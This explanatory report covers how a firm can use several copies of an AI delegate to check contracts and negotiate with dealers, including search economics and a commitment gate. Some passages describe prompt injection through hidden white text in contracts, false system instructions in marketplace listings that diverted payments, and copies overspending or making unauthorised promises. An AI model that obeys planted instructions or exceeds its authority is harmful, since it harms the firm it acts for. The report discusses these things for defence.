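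Those figures make the models look worse than they would be in practice. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that John was not covered, which people also find confusing. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven wordings for 125 of the disputes. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. The researchers also took the verdict from the first word of the answer, so the models had no room to reason. The study still shows why a form should ask plain questions without negatives.

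The wording of a question seems to matter most when the text is open to dispute. In a study by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, GPT-4.1 answered five contested legal questions, each reworded 2,000 times. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed the results in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) and calculated that rewording reversed the verdict at most 3% of the time on two of the questions, but between 28% and 52% on two others. If a copy's reading changes when the question is reworded, the firm should suspect ambiguity in the clause as well as in the question.

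A delegate is told which side it works for, so the most useful change is to ask on behalf of the other party. Arbel and Hoffman described disputes under 145 recent contracts and asked models, in separate sessions, whether one party should win and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the rest, the model in effect found for both parties or for neither. The firm could tell one copy that it advises the dealer and ask when the customer may leave. If that copy finds only one chance to leave, the dealer's lawyer could argue the same.

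Some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between sessions. To separate this from the effect of wording, *JudgeSense* (2026) compares a model's agreement across two wordings with its agreement across identical prompts. If a copy gives the same answer 95% of the time when the question is identical and 85% of the time when it is reworded, the rewording accounts for ten percentage points of the disagreement. Rewording reduced agreement on all four of the study's tasks. The effect appeared smaller when a model ran inside agent software, but only because its answers to identical prompts varied much more there. A firm should therefore measure agreement across identical prompts on the delegate it uses.

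Agreement on repeated questions is weak evidence of how a model responds to changed ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested AI judges by having them choose the better of two responses, then swapping the order of the responses.

| Judge | Runs that matched its majority verdict | Verdicts that changed when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 98.7% | 36.7% |
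| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.6% | 10.5% |

*Results on JudgeBench, the harder of two tests.*

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) put 30 questions about contracts to each model three times in each of four request set-ups. Qwen-3.5-9B's repeated answers agreed within each set-up, so repeating the questions in just one would have made it look as reliable as Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. But one change of set-up altered 24 of Qwen's 90 answers, compared with seven of Gemini's and two of Claude's. Qwen also gave the same wrong answer to four questions all twelve times, so changing the set-up didn't expose those errors.

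### Changing the contract

A copy can also give a consistent answer that doesn't depend on the contract. *Caveat Lector* (2024) quotes a passage by the legal scholar Kolt saying that the early model GPT-3 was sensitive to the wording of questions about contracts but not to the language of the contracts themselves. In Purushothama and colleagues' tests, three small models each gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plain question, so copies of such a model would agree perfectly whatever the policy said.

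In their main experiment, Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of three real contracts and asked six models to choose its effect from four options. With the rest of the contract to read, the models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for lawyers. With only the contract's title, they were still right 68% of the time, because most contracts follow custom, which the models have learned. When the contracts were rewritten to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. Arbel and Hoffman describe the models as "excessively obstinate".

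Custom is a less reliable guide when a deal is unusual. In a further test on 119 recent contracts, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed market or legal convention, and 59.8% when it departed from convention. This split is approximate because another model classified the clauses. All six models were wrong on the same five contracts, and in each of these the hidden clause reversed a convention. Reading a visible clause should be easier than inferring a hidden one, but the same tendency to assume the usual term could explain why two copies out of three read "initial term" as any term.

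In one follow-up question, a manufacturer had made bottles that its customer no longer wanted, and the hidden clause let it charge either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs, the models correctly answered that the customer had to pay, but when asked how much, they chose a wrong answer every time. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price listed in the contract's first section. People did much better. Arbel and Hoffman think the conspicuous price list misled the models. A vote would have returned the listed price almost unanimously, and switching models would not have helped. Manrique and colleagues' models similarly tended to share their mistakes about Colombian law. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel of models offers "replication rather than independent verification".

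The firm can change the document to test whether a copy's answer depends on the right words. The table compares four checks on the renewal clause.

| Check | Example | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Three copies fill in the same form | Identical answers | A slip or an ambiguity |
| Ask for the other party | A copy advises the dealer | The same reading | A framing effect, or an ambiguity the dealer could use |
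| Remove the clause | Delete the renewal clause | "No relevant clause" | Copies are filling in the customary term |
| Alter the clause | Change 60 days to 75 | 75 days | Copies are not following the text |

If a copy gives the same answer after its clause is deleted, the answer may still be right, since the clause may contain the customary term. Altering the clause is the better test because the expected change in the answer is known in advance. It can also test a correction. If the software replaces "initial term" with "current term" and all three copies then agree, those words caused the disagreement, and the firm can send the tested correction to the dealer. In the bottle case, deleting the price list would have shown whether it was influencing the answer.

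These checks are more informative than asking a copy whether anything in the contract looks wrong. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions, omissions and other flaws in more than 7,500 contracts. They showed four small or older models the original and altered versions and asked whether there was any discrepancy. On the larger set of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the flawed documents, but about half of its warnings were false. GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time, worse than guessing. Current models would probably do better, but the firm can avoid this problem by making one known change and checking one field.

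The firm could repeat the whole form, then alter only the clauses that involve large sums, involve long commitments or depart from the dealer's usual terms, because not every field needs every check.

### Text planted in the document

A dealer could also hide instructions for AI readers in the contract, such as white text on a white page telling any AI system to report that the customer can cancel at any time. *PhantomLint* (2025) found hidden instructions of this sort in academic papers, CVs and theses. Every copy that reads the file also reads the hidden text, so all of them may make the same mistake, however many there are. Models from other companies read the hidden text too.

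Visible text can mislead models too. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) gave models legal questions with misleading citations, which often overrode what the models already knew. Large reasoning models were more vulnerable than some smaller models without extended reasoning. On an index where higher scores mean a model's knowledge held up better, GPT-OSS 120B scored 43.1% and Llama 3.1 scored 78.2%. The researchers suspect that models trained to reason at length are more likely to build an argument around whatever text they receive.

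The firm's software can guard against hidden text by converting each page to an image and extracting the words from that, so that the copies receive only what a person would see. The required quotations help with visible text. If a copy supports its answer on renewal with a sentence from the dealer's cover letter, the reviewer will notice that the words do not come from the contract. The software can also give one copy only the renewal clause and the definitions. If that copy's answer differs from the others', a person should find the passage that caused it, which may be a planted sentence or a legitimate exception on another page.

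## How many counterparties to negotiate with at once, and at what price limit

The packaging firm's copies can't tell from one dealer's contract whether another dealer would sell for less, however well they read it. The firm can find out by sending one copy of its delegate to each of several dealers. It must decide how many dealers to approach and what price cap to give the copies, and the two decisions depend on each other.

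### Why more dealers help, and by less each time

The economic theory of search began when Stigler asked, in *The Economics of Information* (1961), how many sellers a buyer should approach when their prices differ. If a share F(p) of sellers charge p or less, the chance that n randomly chosen sellers all charge more than p is [1 − F(p)]ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. When prices are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the lowest of n prices is on average 1/(n + 1) of the way up the range.

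Suppose dealers' prices for the labelling machine range evenly from $38,000 to $46,000. A single dealer charges $42,000 on average. The lowest price averages $40,667 among two dealers, $40,000 among three, $39,143 among six and $38,381 among twenty. Adding a second dealer saves the firm an average of $1,333, a third $667 and a seventh only $143. Stigler's rule is to add dealers until approaching the next one would cost more than it would save. If each negotiation costs the firm $150, mostly in staff time to check the machine, it should approach six dealers.

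Each added seller also saves less than the one before when prices follow a bell curve. By Stigler's figures, the second seller lowers the expected minimum price by 0.56 standard deviations, and the tenth lowers it by only 0.05.

Other dealers also strengthen the firm's position with each one, because a copy can afford to lose a deal if it has an alternative. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, set out a model in which two equally patient bargainers divide the gain from a deal as follows:

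buyer's gain = ½ × (joint gain + buyer's fallback − seller's fallback).

A party's fallback is what it could expect to gain without this deal. Suppose the machine is worth $45,000 to the firm and the dealer would accept $39,000, so they have $6,000 to divide. If neither has an alternative, each gains $3,000 and the price is $42,000. If an offer from another dealer would leave the firm $2,000 better off, the firm gains $4,000 and the price falls to $41,000. If the dealer also has an equally good offer from another customer, the price returns to $42,000.

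When dealers differ, the firm also has to choose which ones to approach. Chade and Smith (2006), in *Simultaneous Search*, study a person who pays to try several options at once but can use only one, such as a student applying to colleges. They prove that if the options succeed or fail independently, the best method is to start with the option worth most on its own and keep adding whichever one most improves the set.

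In one of their examples, converted to dollars, a firm can negotiate with three dealers. Dealer A would save it $10,000 but has only a 10% chance of agreeing, B would save $5,000 with a 90% chance, and C would certainly save $4,800. On its own, A is the least valuable, at $1,000 on average. But the best pair is C and A, which saves $5,320 on average, compared with $4,980 for C and B. Since C already guarantees $4,800, adding a small chance of $10,000 helps the firm more than adding a likely $5,000, which is only $200 better.

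Approaching more sellers can leave a buyer worse off, even if approaching them costs nothing. The economist Miao shows that when sellers must spend money to work out a quote, the buyer may do best by asking only two. This is probably because a seller with many rivals is less likely to recover that expense. The gains from comparing prices also depend on how many other buyers do it. McMillan and Rothschild describe a model with identical sellers in which prices would fall to cost if every buyer compared at least two sellers, and a buyer would then gain nothing by comparing. Price differences may therefore shrink if delegates make comparison easy for everybody.

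### One after another or all at once

The firm could instead approach dealers one at a time and stop when an offer is good enough. McMillan and Rothschild show that if conditions stay the same from one seller to the next, the best rule is to accept the first price at or below a fixed limit p\*. Ignoring the cost of delay, this limit satisfies

cost of one more search = average of max(p\* − P, 0),

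where P is the next seller's price. The right side is the average saving from one more search, counting a price above p\* as no saving. For the packaging firm, p\* is about $39,550. It would approach about five dealers on average, and its price and search costs together would average $39,550, roughly $500 less than if it approached six dealers at once.

Negotiating with one seller at a time is cheaper because the firm stops paying for negotiations once it has a good offer. But if each negotiation takes three days, five of them take more than two weeks, and somebody else may buy the best machine in the meantime.

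### A formula for threads and cap together

*Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) considers a buyer with no time for a second attempt. The buyer is a trading platform that has accepted a customer's order and must buy the item before a deadline. It starts several negotiation threads at once, all with the same price cap, and needs only one seller to accept. The table applies the paper's symbols to the packaging firm.

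| Symbol | Meaning | Packaging firm |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of suitable sellers | 6 |
| m | Number of threads | The firm chooses |
| b | Price cap | The firm chooses |
| q | Chance that a given seller accepts the cap | Depends on b |
| V | Value of a completed purchase, before the price | $45,000 |
| L | Loss if no seller accepts | $1,000 |
| κ | Cost of each thread | $150 |
| δ | Cost of each acceptance beyond the first | $500 |

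A seller accepts if its reservation price is at or below the cap b, so q is the share of sellers who meet that condition. If reservation prices are spread evenly from $38,000 to $46,000, a cap of $40,000 gives q = 0.25.

Each seller refuses with probability 1 − q. If sellers decide independently, all m of them refuse with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one accepts is

S = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

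With six dealers and a $40,000 cap, S is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%. On average mq sellers accept, which is 1.5 here. The buyer keeps one acceptance whenever there is one, so the expected number of surplus acceptances is

D = mq − S,

or 0.68. The buyer's expected profit is then

Π = (V − b)S − L(1 − S) − κm − δD.

The first term is the $5,000 gain from a completed purchase multiplied by its 82% chance, or $4,110. The second is the $1,000 loss from failure multiplied by its 18% chance, or $178. Six threads cost $900, and surplus acceptances cost $339 on average. That leaves an expected profit of $2,693. The formula assumes that the buyer pays the full cap, so it understates the profit of a delegate that sometimes pays less.

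| | Cap of $42,000 | Cap of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One dealer | $850 | $350 |
| Six dealers | $1,030 | $2,690 |

*Expected profit, calculated from the formula.*

The best cap is $42,000 with one dealer, because a lower one fails too often, and close to $40,000 with six. If the firm adds five dealers but leaves the cap at $42,000, it gains only $180, because it overpays and has to withdraw from an average of two deals.

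### When to stop adding threads

Xu and Zhu's first result is a stopping point. If the cap stays the same, adding one more thread to m existing ones changes expected profit by

(V + L + δ − b)q(1 − q)ᵐ − κ − δq.

The new thread turns failure into success only if the first m sellers all refuse and the new one accepts, which has probability q(1 − q)ᵐ. Each added thread reduces that probability by a fraction q, while the costs κ and δq stay the same. (The bracket includes δ because the buyer doesn't have to cancel its only acceptance.) The buyer should stop adding threads when the change is no longer positive, however many sellers remain.

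The second result is that a buyer with more threads should set a lower cap, or at least not a higher one. This holds when each increase in the chance of acceptance costs at least as much as the one before. Xu and Zhu illustrate it with a market of 20 sellers whose reservation prices average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and set V = 1.4, L = 0.2, κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Threads | Best cap | Chance that a given seller accepts | Chance that at least one accepts | Expected profit |
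|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 54% | 54% | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 44% | 68% | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 33% | 79% | 0.354 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 22% | 87% | 0.444 |
| 13 | 0.65 | 16% | 90% | 0.465 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 12% | 92% | 0.444 |

*The rows for two, four and eight threads are calculations from Xu and Zhu's formula.*

The best plan uses 13 threads with a price cap of 0.648. Each seller accepts with probability q = 0.161, and the buyer fills 89.8% of its orders. At this cap, the 13th thread adds 0.0016 to expected profit, and a 14th would subtract about as much. The exact number of threads matters little, because most of the gain comes from the first few. Using eight threads earns 95% of the maximum, as does using all 20.

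Several sellers may accept even when the price cap is low. No seller accepts in 10.2% of orders, and exactly one does in 13 × 0.161 × 0.839¹² = 25.5%. Two or more therefore accept in about 64%, so a buyer using this plan needs to decide how to handle multiple acceptances before it starts. The plan is workable with this many because each surplus acceptance costs only 0.05, or 5% of the average reservation price. When Xu and Zhu raised that cost from 0 to 0.20, the best number of threads fell from 15 to nine. A surplus contract that the firm had signed and could not cancel would cost far more.

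The cost of each negotiation thread matters even more. When Xu and Zhu raised it from 0.001 to 0.06, the best number of threads fell from 20 to 4, and the buyer had to raise its price limit to compensate. Computing is usually a small part of this cost for a principal. Someone may also have to inspect the goods or check the seller, and Xu and Zhu suggest counting the time sellers spend negotiating.

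### When price differences help

The third result concerns *dispersion*, or how widely sellers' reservation prices vary around their average. In ordinary search, where the buyer can always try another seller, McMillan and Rothschild show that more dispersion makes searching more valuable. With a single round of negotiations, Xu and Zhu find that more dispersion helps the buyer if q is below one half and hurts the buyer if it is above.

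Suppose the dealers' range widens from $38,000–$46,000 to $36,000–$48,000, with the same average. A firm with six threads needs a cap that only a quarter of the dealers would accept, and that cap falls from $40,000 to $39,000. But a firm that knows only one dealer and wants an 80% chance of a deal must raise its cap from $44,400 to $45,600. The wider range helps the first firm because some dealers will now accept less, but it hurts the second because its cap must be high enough to satisfy expensive dealers. At q = 0.5 the cap equals the average reservation price, so a small change in dispersion makes no difference. The proof assumes that prices spread out symmetrically.

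### Comparison with simpler plans

Xu and Zhu compared their method with four simpler ones in 1,944 configurations, covering every combination of six seller counts, four levels of dispersion and three levels each of V, L, κ and δ. They measured each plan's total gain over cancelling the order immediately.

| Plan | Share of the best plan's gain | Configurations within 1% of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
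| One thread, best cap | 61% | 29% |
| A thread for every seller, best cap | 86% | 63% |
| Cap at the average reservation price, best number of threads | 73% | 9% |
| Cap that 80% of sellers would accept, best number of threads | 44% | 4% |

The full method can produce any plan that the simpler methods can, so they could not have beaten it, and only the size of the gaps is informative. Contacting every seller usually lost little if the buyer also chose the right cap, but a third of the configurations had only one or two sellers, which left little room for a mistake. With 50 sellers, contacting everyone lost 0.211 per order on average, and the best plan used 17 threads.

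The full method also requires the buyer to know how likely sellers are to accept each price. In a market where the best plan earned 0.519, estimating this from 25 past reservation prices lowered the buyer's earnings by an average of 0.069 per order. With 1,000 past prices, the average loss fell to 0.003. Xu and Zhu acknowledge that this test was generous because the estimates used sellers' true reservation prices. A real buyer usually learns only whether a seller accepted a particular offer.

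### Sellers that refuse together

The independence assumption matters more than any of these estimates. In the same market, with 20 sellers and a standard deviation of 0.35, the best plan for independent sellers uses 14 threads and a price cap of 0.577. Xu and Zhu then added a shock shared by all the sellers, with a correlation of ρ = 0.7 between sellers' willingness to accept (not between copies' errors). Each seller was still as likely to accept as before, but sellers now tended to accept or refuse together.

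| Plan | Threads | Cap | Profit at ρ = 0.7 | Orders filled at ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for independent sellers | 14 | 0.58 | 0.042 | about 45% |
| Corrected for correlation | 4 | 0.83 | 0.169 | about 59% |

*The last column and the second cap follow from the published figures and the profit formula.*

The plan made for independent sellers lost over 90% of its profit and did worse than one thread with the best cap, which earns 0.090 whether or not sellers are correlated. The corrected plan fills more orders with ten fewer threads, because each seller is more likely to accept the higher cap. In a working-paper version of their study, Chade and Smith similarly advise searchers to take risks and not to insure themselves with a safe choice, unless the chances of success are positively correlated.

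Xu and Zhu do not say where a shared shock might come from. One source could be the sellers' software, although this is an inference that they did not test in their simulations. If many dealers use delegates that run on the same language model, an argument that fails to persuade one delegate will probably fail with the others, and an update to the model could make all the delegates stricter on the same day. The dealers' own costs and inventories would still differ, so the correlation might be well below 0.7.

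The buyer's own copies could have the same effect. If they all make the same clumsy opening offer or misread the firm's delivery requirements in the same way, they could lose every dealer at once. The firm can check its records for either problem. If each dealer accepts about a quarter of the time, six independent dealers will all refuse in about 18% of purchases. If all six refuse in 40%, something is making them refuse together, and the firm should plan for fewer threads with a higher cap.

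### When there is time for a second round

The formula covers buying one item in a single round of negotiations, with price as the only term. Xu and Zhu point out that if a buyer could retry immediately at negligible cost, negotiating with sellers one at a time would do at least as well as negotiating with them all at once.

The packaging firm would earn $2,693 on average by approaching six dealers at once with a $40,000 cap. If it instead approached the same dealers one at a time and stopped at the first acceptance, its expected profit would rise to about $3,440. It would succeed just as often, but would pay for only 3.3 threads on average and never have a surplus acceptance. This calculation assigns no cost to delay, so the firm should negotiate with all six at once only if the time saved is worth at least about $750.

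It can also combine the two methods. *Optimal Search* (Morgan and Manning, 1985) analyses buyers who choose both the number of rounds and the number of sellers in each round. Searching in sequence and searching all at once are special cases of this. If the packaging firm approached three dealers first, and the other three only if all of those refused, it would earn about $3,170. That is nearly two-thirds of the gain from going one at a time, and it takes at most two rounds instead of six.

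### What happens with real language models

Xu and Zhu's tests used a program to simulate each seller's decision and involved no language models. Experiments with language models suggest that the models often fail to use the advantage of having several counterparties.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse case, where one seller negotiates with three buyers. Each buyer had a different secret budget, and the seller could send seven messages in total, at most three to any buyer. GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, contacted an average of 2.94 buyers. Yet only 38.2% of its deals were with the buyer who had the biggest budget, barely better than the third expected by chance. When it made a deal, it captured just 18% of the range between its cost and the list price.

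The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for profit. It contacted 2.47 buyers on average, fewer than GPT-5.1, but made 99.5% of its deals with the best one and captured 70% of the range. In one sale, it asked each of three buyers for the full list price of $34.99 and watched who raised their bid. One buyer went from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted. Before training, it had talked to only one buyer about that product and sold it for $19.00, 25 cents above cost.

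The main test made the best buyer unusually hard to find, because every buyer had to open with a bid of 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever its budget. In a second test, five buyers could choose their own opening bids, and the one with the biggest budget made the highest opening bid 63.7% of the time. The trained model still led in this test, but by less.

Models acting as buyers can have similar trouble. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), outcomes got worse when agents had more businesses to choose from. Most models contacted only a few businesses and tended to accept early proposals. In the AgenticPay benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that average scores fell from 36.4 in one-to-one negotiations to 30.7 in markets with more buyers or sellers. The weakest model's score fell by 11.5 points, while the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each fell by less than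 two.

A firm that runs one copy per dealer can avoid some of these failures. No copy has to ration its messages among dealers, and ordinary software can compare the final offers. The software can prevent copies from accepting an offer until all the dealers have replied or the deadline arrives, which guards against settling for the first acceptable price.

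## Keeping simultaneous negotiations consistent and avoiding double commitments

With six copies negotiating at once, the packaging firm could end up owning two labelling machines. This can happen even if every copy follows its instructions, because each sees only its own conversation. Dealer A may accept one copy's $40,000 offer while another copy's $40,000 offer to dealer B is still open.

### One coordinator, several negotiators

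Researchers call this kind of problem *one-to-many negotiation* and have studied it since the early 2000s, mostly with hand-written strategies rather than language models. A common design has a *negotiator* for each counterparty and a *coordinator* that tracks the overall goal and sets the negotiators' targets. In the packaging firm's case, the copies are the negotiators, and the coordinator can be ordinary software.

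The coordinator's job depends on how the deals affect one another. *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) classifies 22 papers on this basis. In nearly half of them the buyer wants a single deal, as the packaging firm does. The threads still affect one another, because any further deal has to be better than the one already agreed. Once one dealer has agreed to $40,000, the other copies should seek a lower price.

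When the buyer wants several deals, coordination is easiest if the total value depends only on how good each deal is by itself. Florijn and colleagues call this a *local* utility function, and it lets each copy focus on its own negotiation. With a *global* utility function, only the complete set of deals has a value. For example, if the buyer needs a labelling machine and a conveyor to feed it, a good deal on the machine is worth nothing if the copy negotiating for the conveyor fails to get one.

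A shared budget also makes deals depend on each other. Say the firm has $60,000 for a labelling machine and a shrink-wrapper. Fixed caps of $41,000 and $19,000 keep spending within budget, but they rule out buying a machine at $41,500 and a wrapper at $17,000, a total of only $58,500. Caps of $42,000 and $22,000 allow that pair but also let the copies spend $64,000. A coordinator can avoid both problems by adjusting one copy's cap as soon as the other reports a price.

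A firm that has exceeded its budget has to cancel something, because buying more can't fix the overspending. But after completing a bundle, the firm can keep looking for better prices, since another deal doesn't make the bundle incomplete, as long as it can cancel the deals it replaces.

Splitting one order among several suppliers is harder still. Baarslag (2024), in *Multi-deal Negotiation*, suggests combining partial offers term by term. If one supplier offers 600 rolls of labels at $20 within five days and another offers 400 at $25 within nine, the firm would get 1,000 rolls at an average of $22 within nine days. With five suppliers that each have up to 100 units, there are over ten billion ways to divide an order. When only price and quantity matter, buying from the cheapest supplier first reduces the number to 505. But Baarslag considers the general problem, with many terms and deals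 at once, largely unsolved.

Negotiating with many suppliers does not always require this much coordination. Walmart has used Pactum's software to negotiate with many suppliers, but if each supplies something different, accepting one offer doesn't make another redundant. Coordination is harder for a freight brokerage when several trucking companies are negotiating for the same load.

### The same double acceptance under three protocols

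Florijn and colleagues describe a 2002 protocol by Rahwan, Kowalczyk and Pham as one of the first for one-to-many negotiation. In it, a buyer needs a deal with just one of several sellers, and a coordinator gives each negotiator a target for how good that deal should be. Nguyen and Jennings developed new strategies for such negotiations in 2004, and in 2005 they let agents cancel deals. The 2012 protocol of Williams, Robu, Gerding and Jennings allows cancellation and includes a confirmation step. Their buyer seeks one deal before a deadline, and its score depends on the terms, the time taken and a fixed penalty for each cancellation.

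These protocols differ in when an acceptance becomes binding. In the table's example, two copies have each offered a different dealer $40,000 for a machine.

| Time | Acceptance binds at once | Acceptance needs confirmation | Either side can withdraw for $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Dealer A accepts, and the firm has bought a machine | Dealer A accepts, but there is no deal yet | Dealer A accepts, and the firm has a deal it can cancel |
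| 10:06 | Dealer B accepts, and the firm has bought a second machine | Dealer B accepts, but there is no deal yet | Dealer B accepts, and the firm has two deals |
| 10:10 | Nothing left to decide | The firm confirms A and turns B down | The firm keeps A and pays B $500 |
| Outcome | Two machines for $80,000 | One machine for $40,000 | One machine for $40,500 |

If acceptance binds at once, the buyer bears the whole risk. The earlier plan of six threads with a $40,000 cap earned $2,693 on average, assuming each surplus acceptance cost $500. If the firm instead had to resell each surplus machine at a $6,000 loss, the same plan would lose about $1,040. The firm could keep only one offer open at a time, but that gives up the speed of simultaneous negotiation. A better solution is for the copies to ask each dealer for a final offer and make no binding offers themselves. The firm then decides which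 offer to accept, if any.

Requiring confirmation moves much of the risk to the dealers. Dealer B may set a machine aside and turn another customer away, only for the buyer not to confirm. The buyer also takes a risk, because dealer A may sell to somebody else before the buyer confirms. A short deadline for confirming limits the risk on both sides.

The size of a withdrawal fee determines how the buyer and dealer share the risk. A $500 fee fully compensates dealer B only if losing the sale costs it no more than $500. With that fee, it is worth it for the buyer to cancel a $40,000 deal for any offer below $39,500. Florijn and colleagues point out that no deal is binding if withdrawal is free. Dealers can withdraw too, so dealer A might pay the $500 after the firm has sent the other five away.

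About 40% of the protocols in the survey allow withdrawal, and a third require confirmation. Two also have a message for asking the other side to reserve a deal in case of a later withdrawal.

### How language models handle several counterparties

Confirmation and withdrawal help only if the buyer uses them to compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI assistants order meals or hire contractors, the assistants rarely compared offers. They chose the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The order of businesses in the search results had much less effect on the leading models' choices, so the bias came mainly from the order in which proposals arrived.

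Taking the first proposal may partly explain why the assistants did worse with more businesses to choose from. Expanding the search results from three businesses to a hundred reduced consumers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (at its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may arrive first.

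If dealers' prices range evenly from $38,000 to $46,000, a copy that takes the first price below the packaging firm's $42,000 cap pays $40,000 on average. Waiting for all six dealers and taking the lowest price would save the firm about $860.

In the AgenticPay benchmark by Liu and colleagues, how far scores fall in markets with several buyers or sellers depends on the model.

| Model | Points lost | One buyer, one seller | Several buyers or sellers |
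|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.7 | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 7.7 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 11.5 | 31.5 | 20.0 |

*Average scores. The maximum is 100.*

Part of the fall comes from the scoring. In one-to-one talks, the benchmark compares a deal with the best contract those two parties could have made. In a larger market, it compares the deal with the best contract any buyer and seller could have made, so a good deal with the wrong partner loses points. This is a reasonable standard for a firm choosing among dealers, but the lower scores do not necessarily reflect worse bargaining. GPT-5.4's small drop could also be due to chance, given how much its scores vary between runs.

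Keeping track of opponents seems to matter more in larger markets. The agents normally write a private estimate of the other side's limit and tactics before each message. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from the Qwen agent, its score fell by 3.5 points in one-to-one talks and 5.7 in larger markets.

### When every copy can commit the principal

A firm that lets each copy close its own deal also multiplies the opportunities for a copy to exceed its authority, for example by paying above the cap or promising a deposit that the firm has ruled out. If each thread does this 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in 13 threads is

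1 − 0.98¹³ = 23%.

Zhu and colleagues measured overspending rates of 0.36% to 11.76%, depending on the model. At those rates, the chance of at least one overspend in 13 independent threads would range from 5% to 80%. A firm with a tight cap would face a higher chance, because the measured rates include buyers with generous budgets, who never overspent.

Copies are unlikely to err independently, which changes the pattern of breaches but not their average number.

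| Correlation between threads | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of breaches when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2% | 13 |

*For 13 threads that each exceed their authority 2% of the time. The middle row uses the beta-binomial model.*

In every row, a firm that makes 50 purchases a year this way can expect 13 breaches. These are spread over the year if errors are independent, but if errors are strongly correlated, most purchases have no breach and then several copies make the same unauthorised promise on the same day. A firm that has seen no breach in its first ten purchases may therefore still be exposed to several at once.

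Counterparties can also look for weaknesses deliberately. If a dealer finds that a copy concedes whenever it is told another customer is waiting, the trick will probably work on the next copy too. A human buyer who fell for it once might be more careful afterwards, but a new copy starts without any information from the earlier conversation unless the firm's software passes on a warning. The dealer can easily keep experimenting, and if it shares what it learns, other dealers can use it too.

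How serious this is depends on the model. In *Magentic Marketplace*, some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or false system instructions in their descriptions. The false instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the assistants ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open-weight models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme clause, such as a right to refunds for a century, and the GPT-5.4 and Qwen sellers consistently refused. These attacks followed fixed scripts, whereas a real dealer could adjust its approach until something worked.

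### A single commitment gate

The firm can let all its copies negotiate but none of them commit. Every binding message then has to pass through one piece of ordinary software, a *commitment gate*.

1. A copy submits a dealer's complete final offer, including the total price, all other terms and the time at which the offer expires.
2. The gate waits until every dealer has answered or the earliest good offer is about to expire, and then picks the best offer.
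3. It checks this offer against the firm's limits. For a large purchase, it can also hold a vote of fresh copies or ask a manager.
4. It marks the purchase as taken before it sends the acceptance. If another copy asks to buy a machine a fraction of a second later, the gate refuses.
5. It sends the acceptance with an order number. If the connection fails and the gate has to send the message again, the dealer can see that it is the same order.
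6. It tells the other copies to end their negotiations politely.

If purchases share a budget, the gate also sets the money aside in step 4, so that two copies can't spend the same dollars.

The gate accepts only one offer per purchase, so a breach in any of the other 12 threads doesn't bind the firm. If breaches don't affect which offer wins, the chance of a binding breach falls from 23% to 2%. If the checks also catch 19 out of 20 breaches, it falls to 0.1%.

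The assumption about which offer wins may be too optimistic. A copy that has promised to pay the whole price in advance will probably get a lower price than the other copies, and a gate that compares only prices will choose its deal. In the worst case, the gate chooses a deal with a breach whenever there is one, and the chance of choosing a breach, before the checks, is back to 23%. The gate therefore has to compare complete offers, and the dealer's final text has to list everything the dealer expects from the firm, including anything a copy promised during the negotiation.

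A gate controls what copies sign but not what they say. One copy may tell dealer A that the firm needs delivery by March while another tells dealer B that there is no hurry. Two copies may each tell their own dealer that it is the firm's preferred supplier. The coordinator can prevent much of this by giving all copies the same written facts about the purchase, and by letting them mention a rival offer only if the gate has a record of it. The coordinator should pass prices, terms and deadlines between copies but not the dealers' own words, because text that misleads one copy could then mislead all six.

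*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes a similar way of dividing authority. The holder of a master digital key can act for the whole organisation and issue *tokens*, which give other AI systems permissions limited by time, amount or purpose. The packaging firm could give each copy a token to exchange messages with one dealer until Friday, while only the gate would have permission to buy.

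### The legal effect of two acceptances

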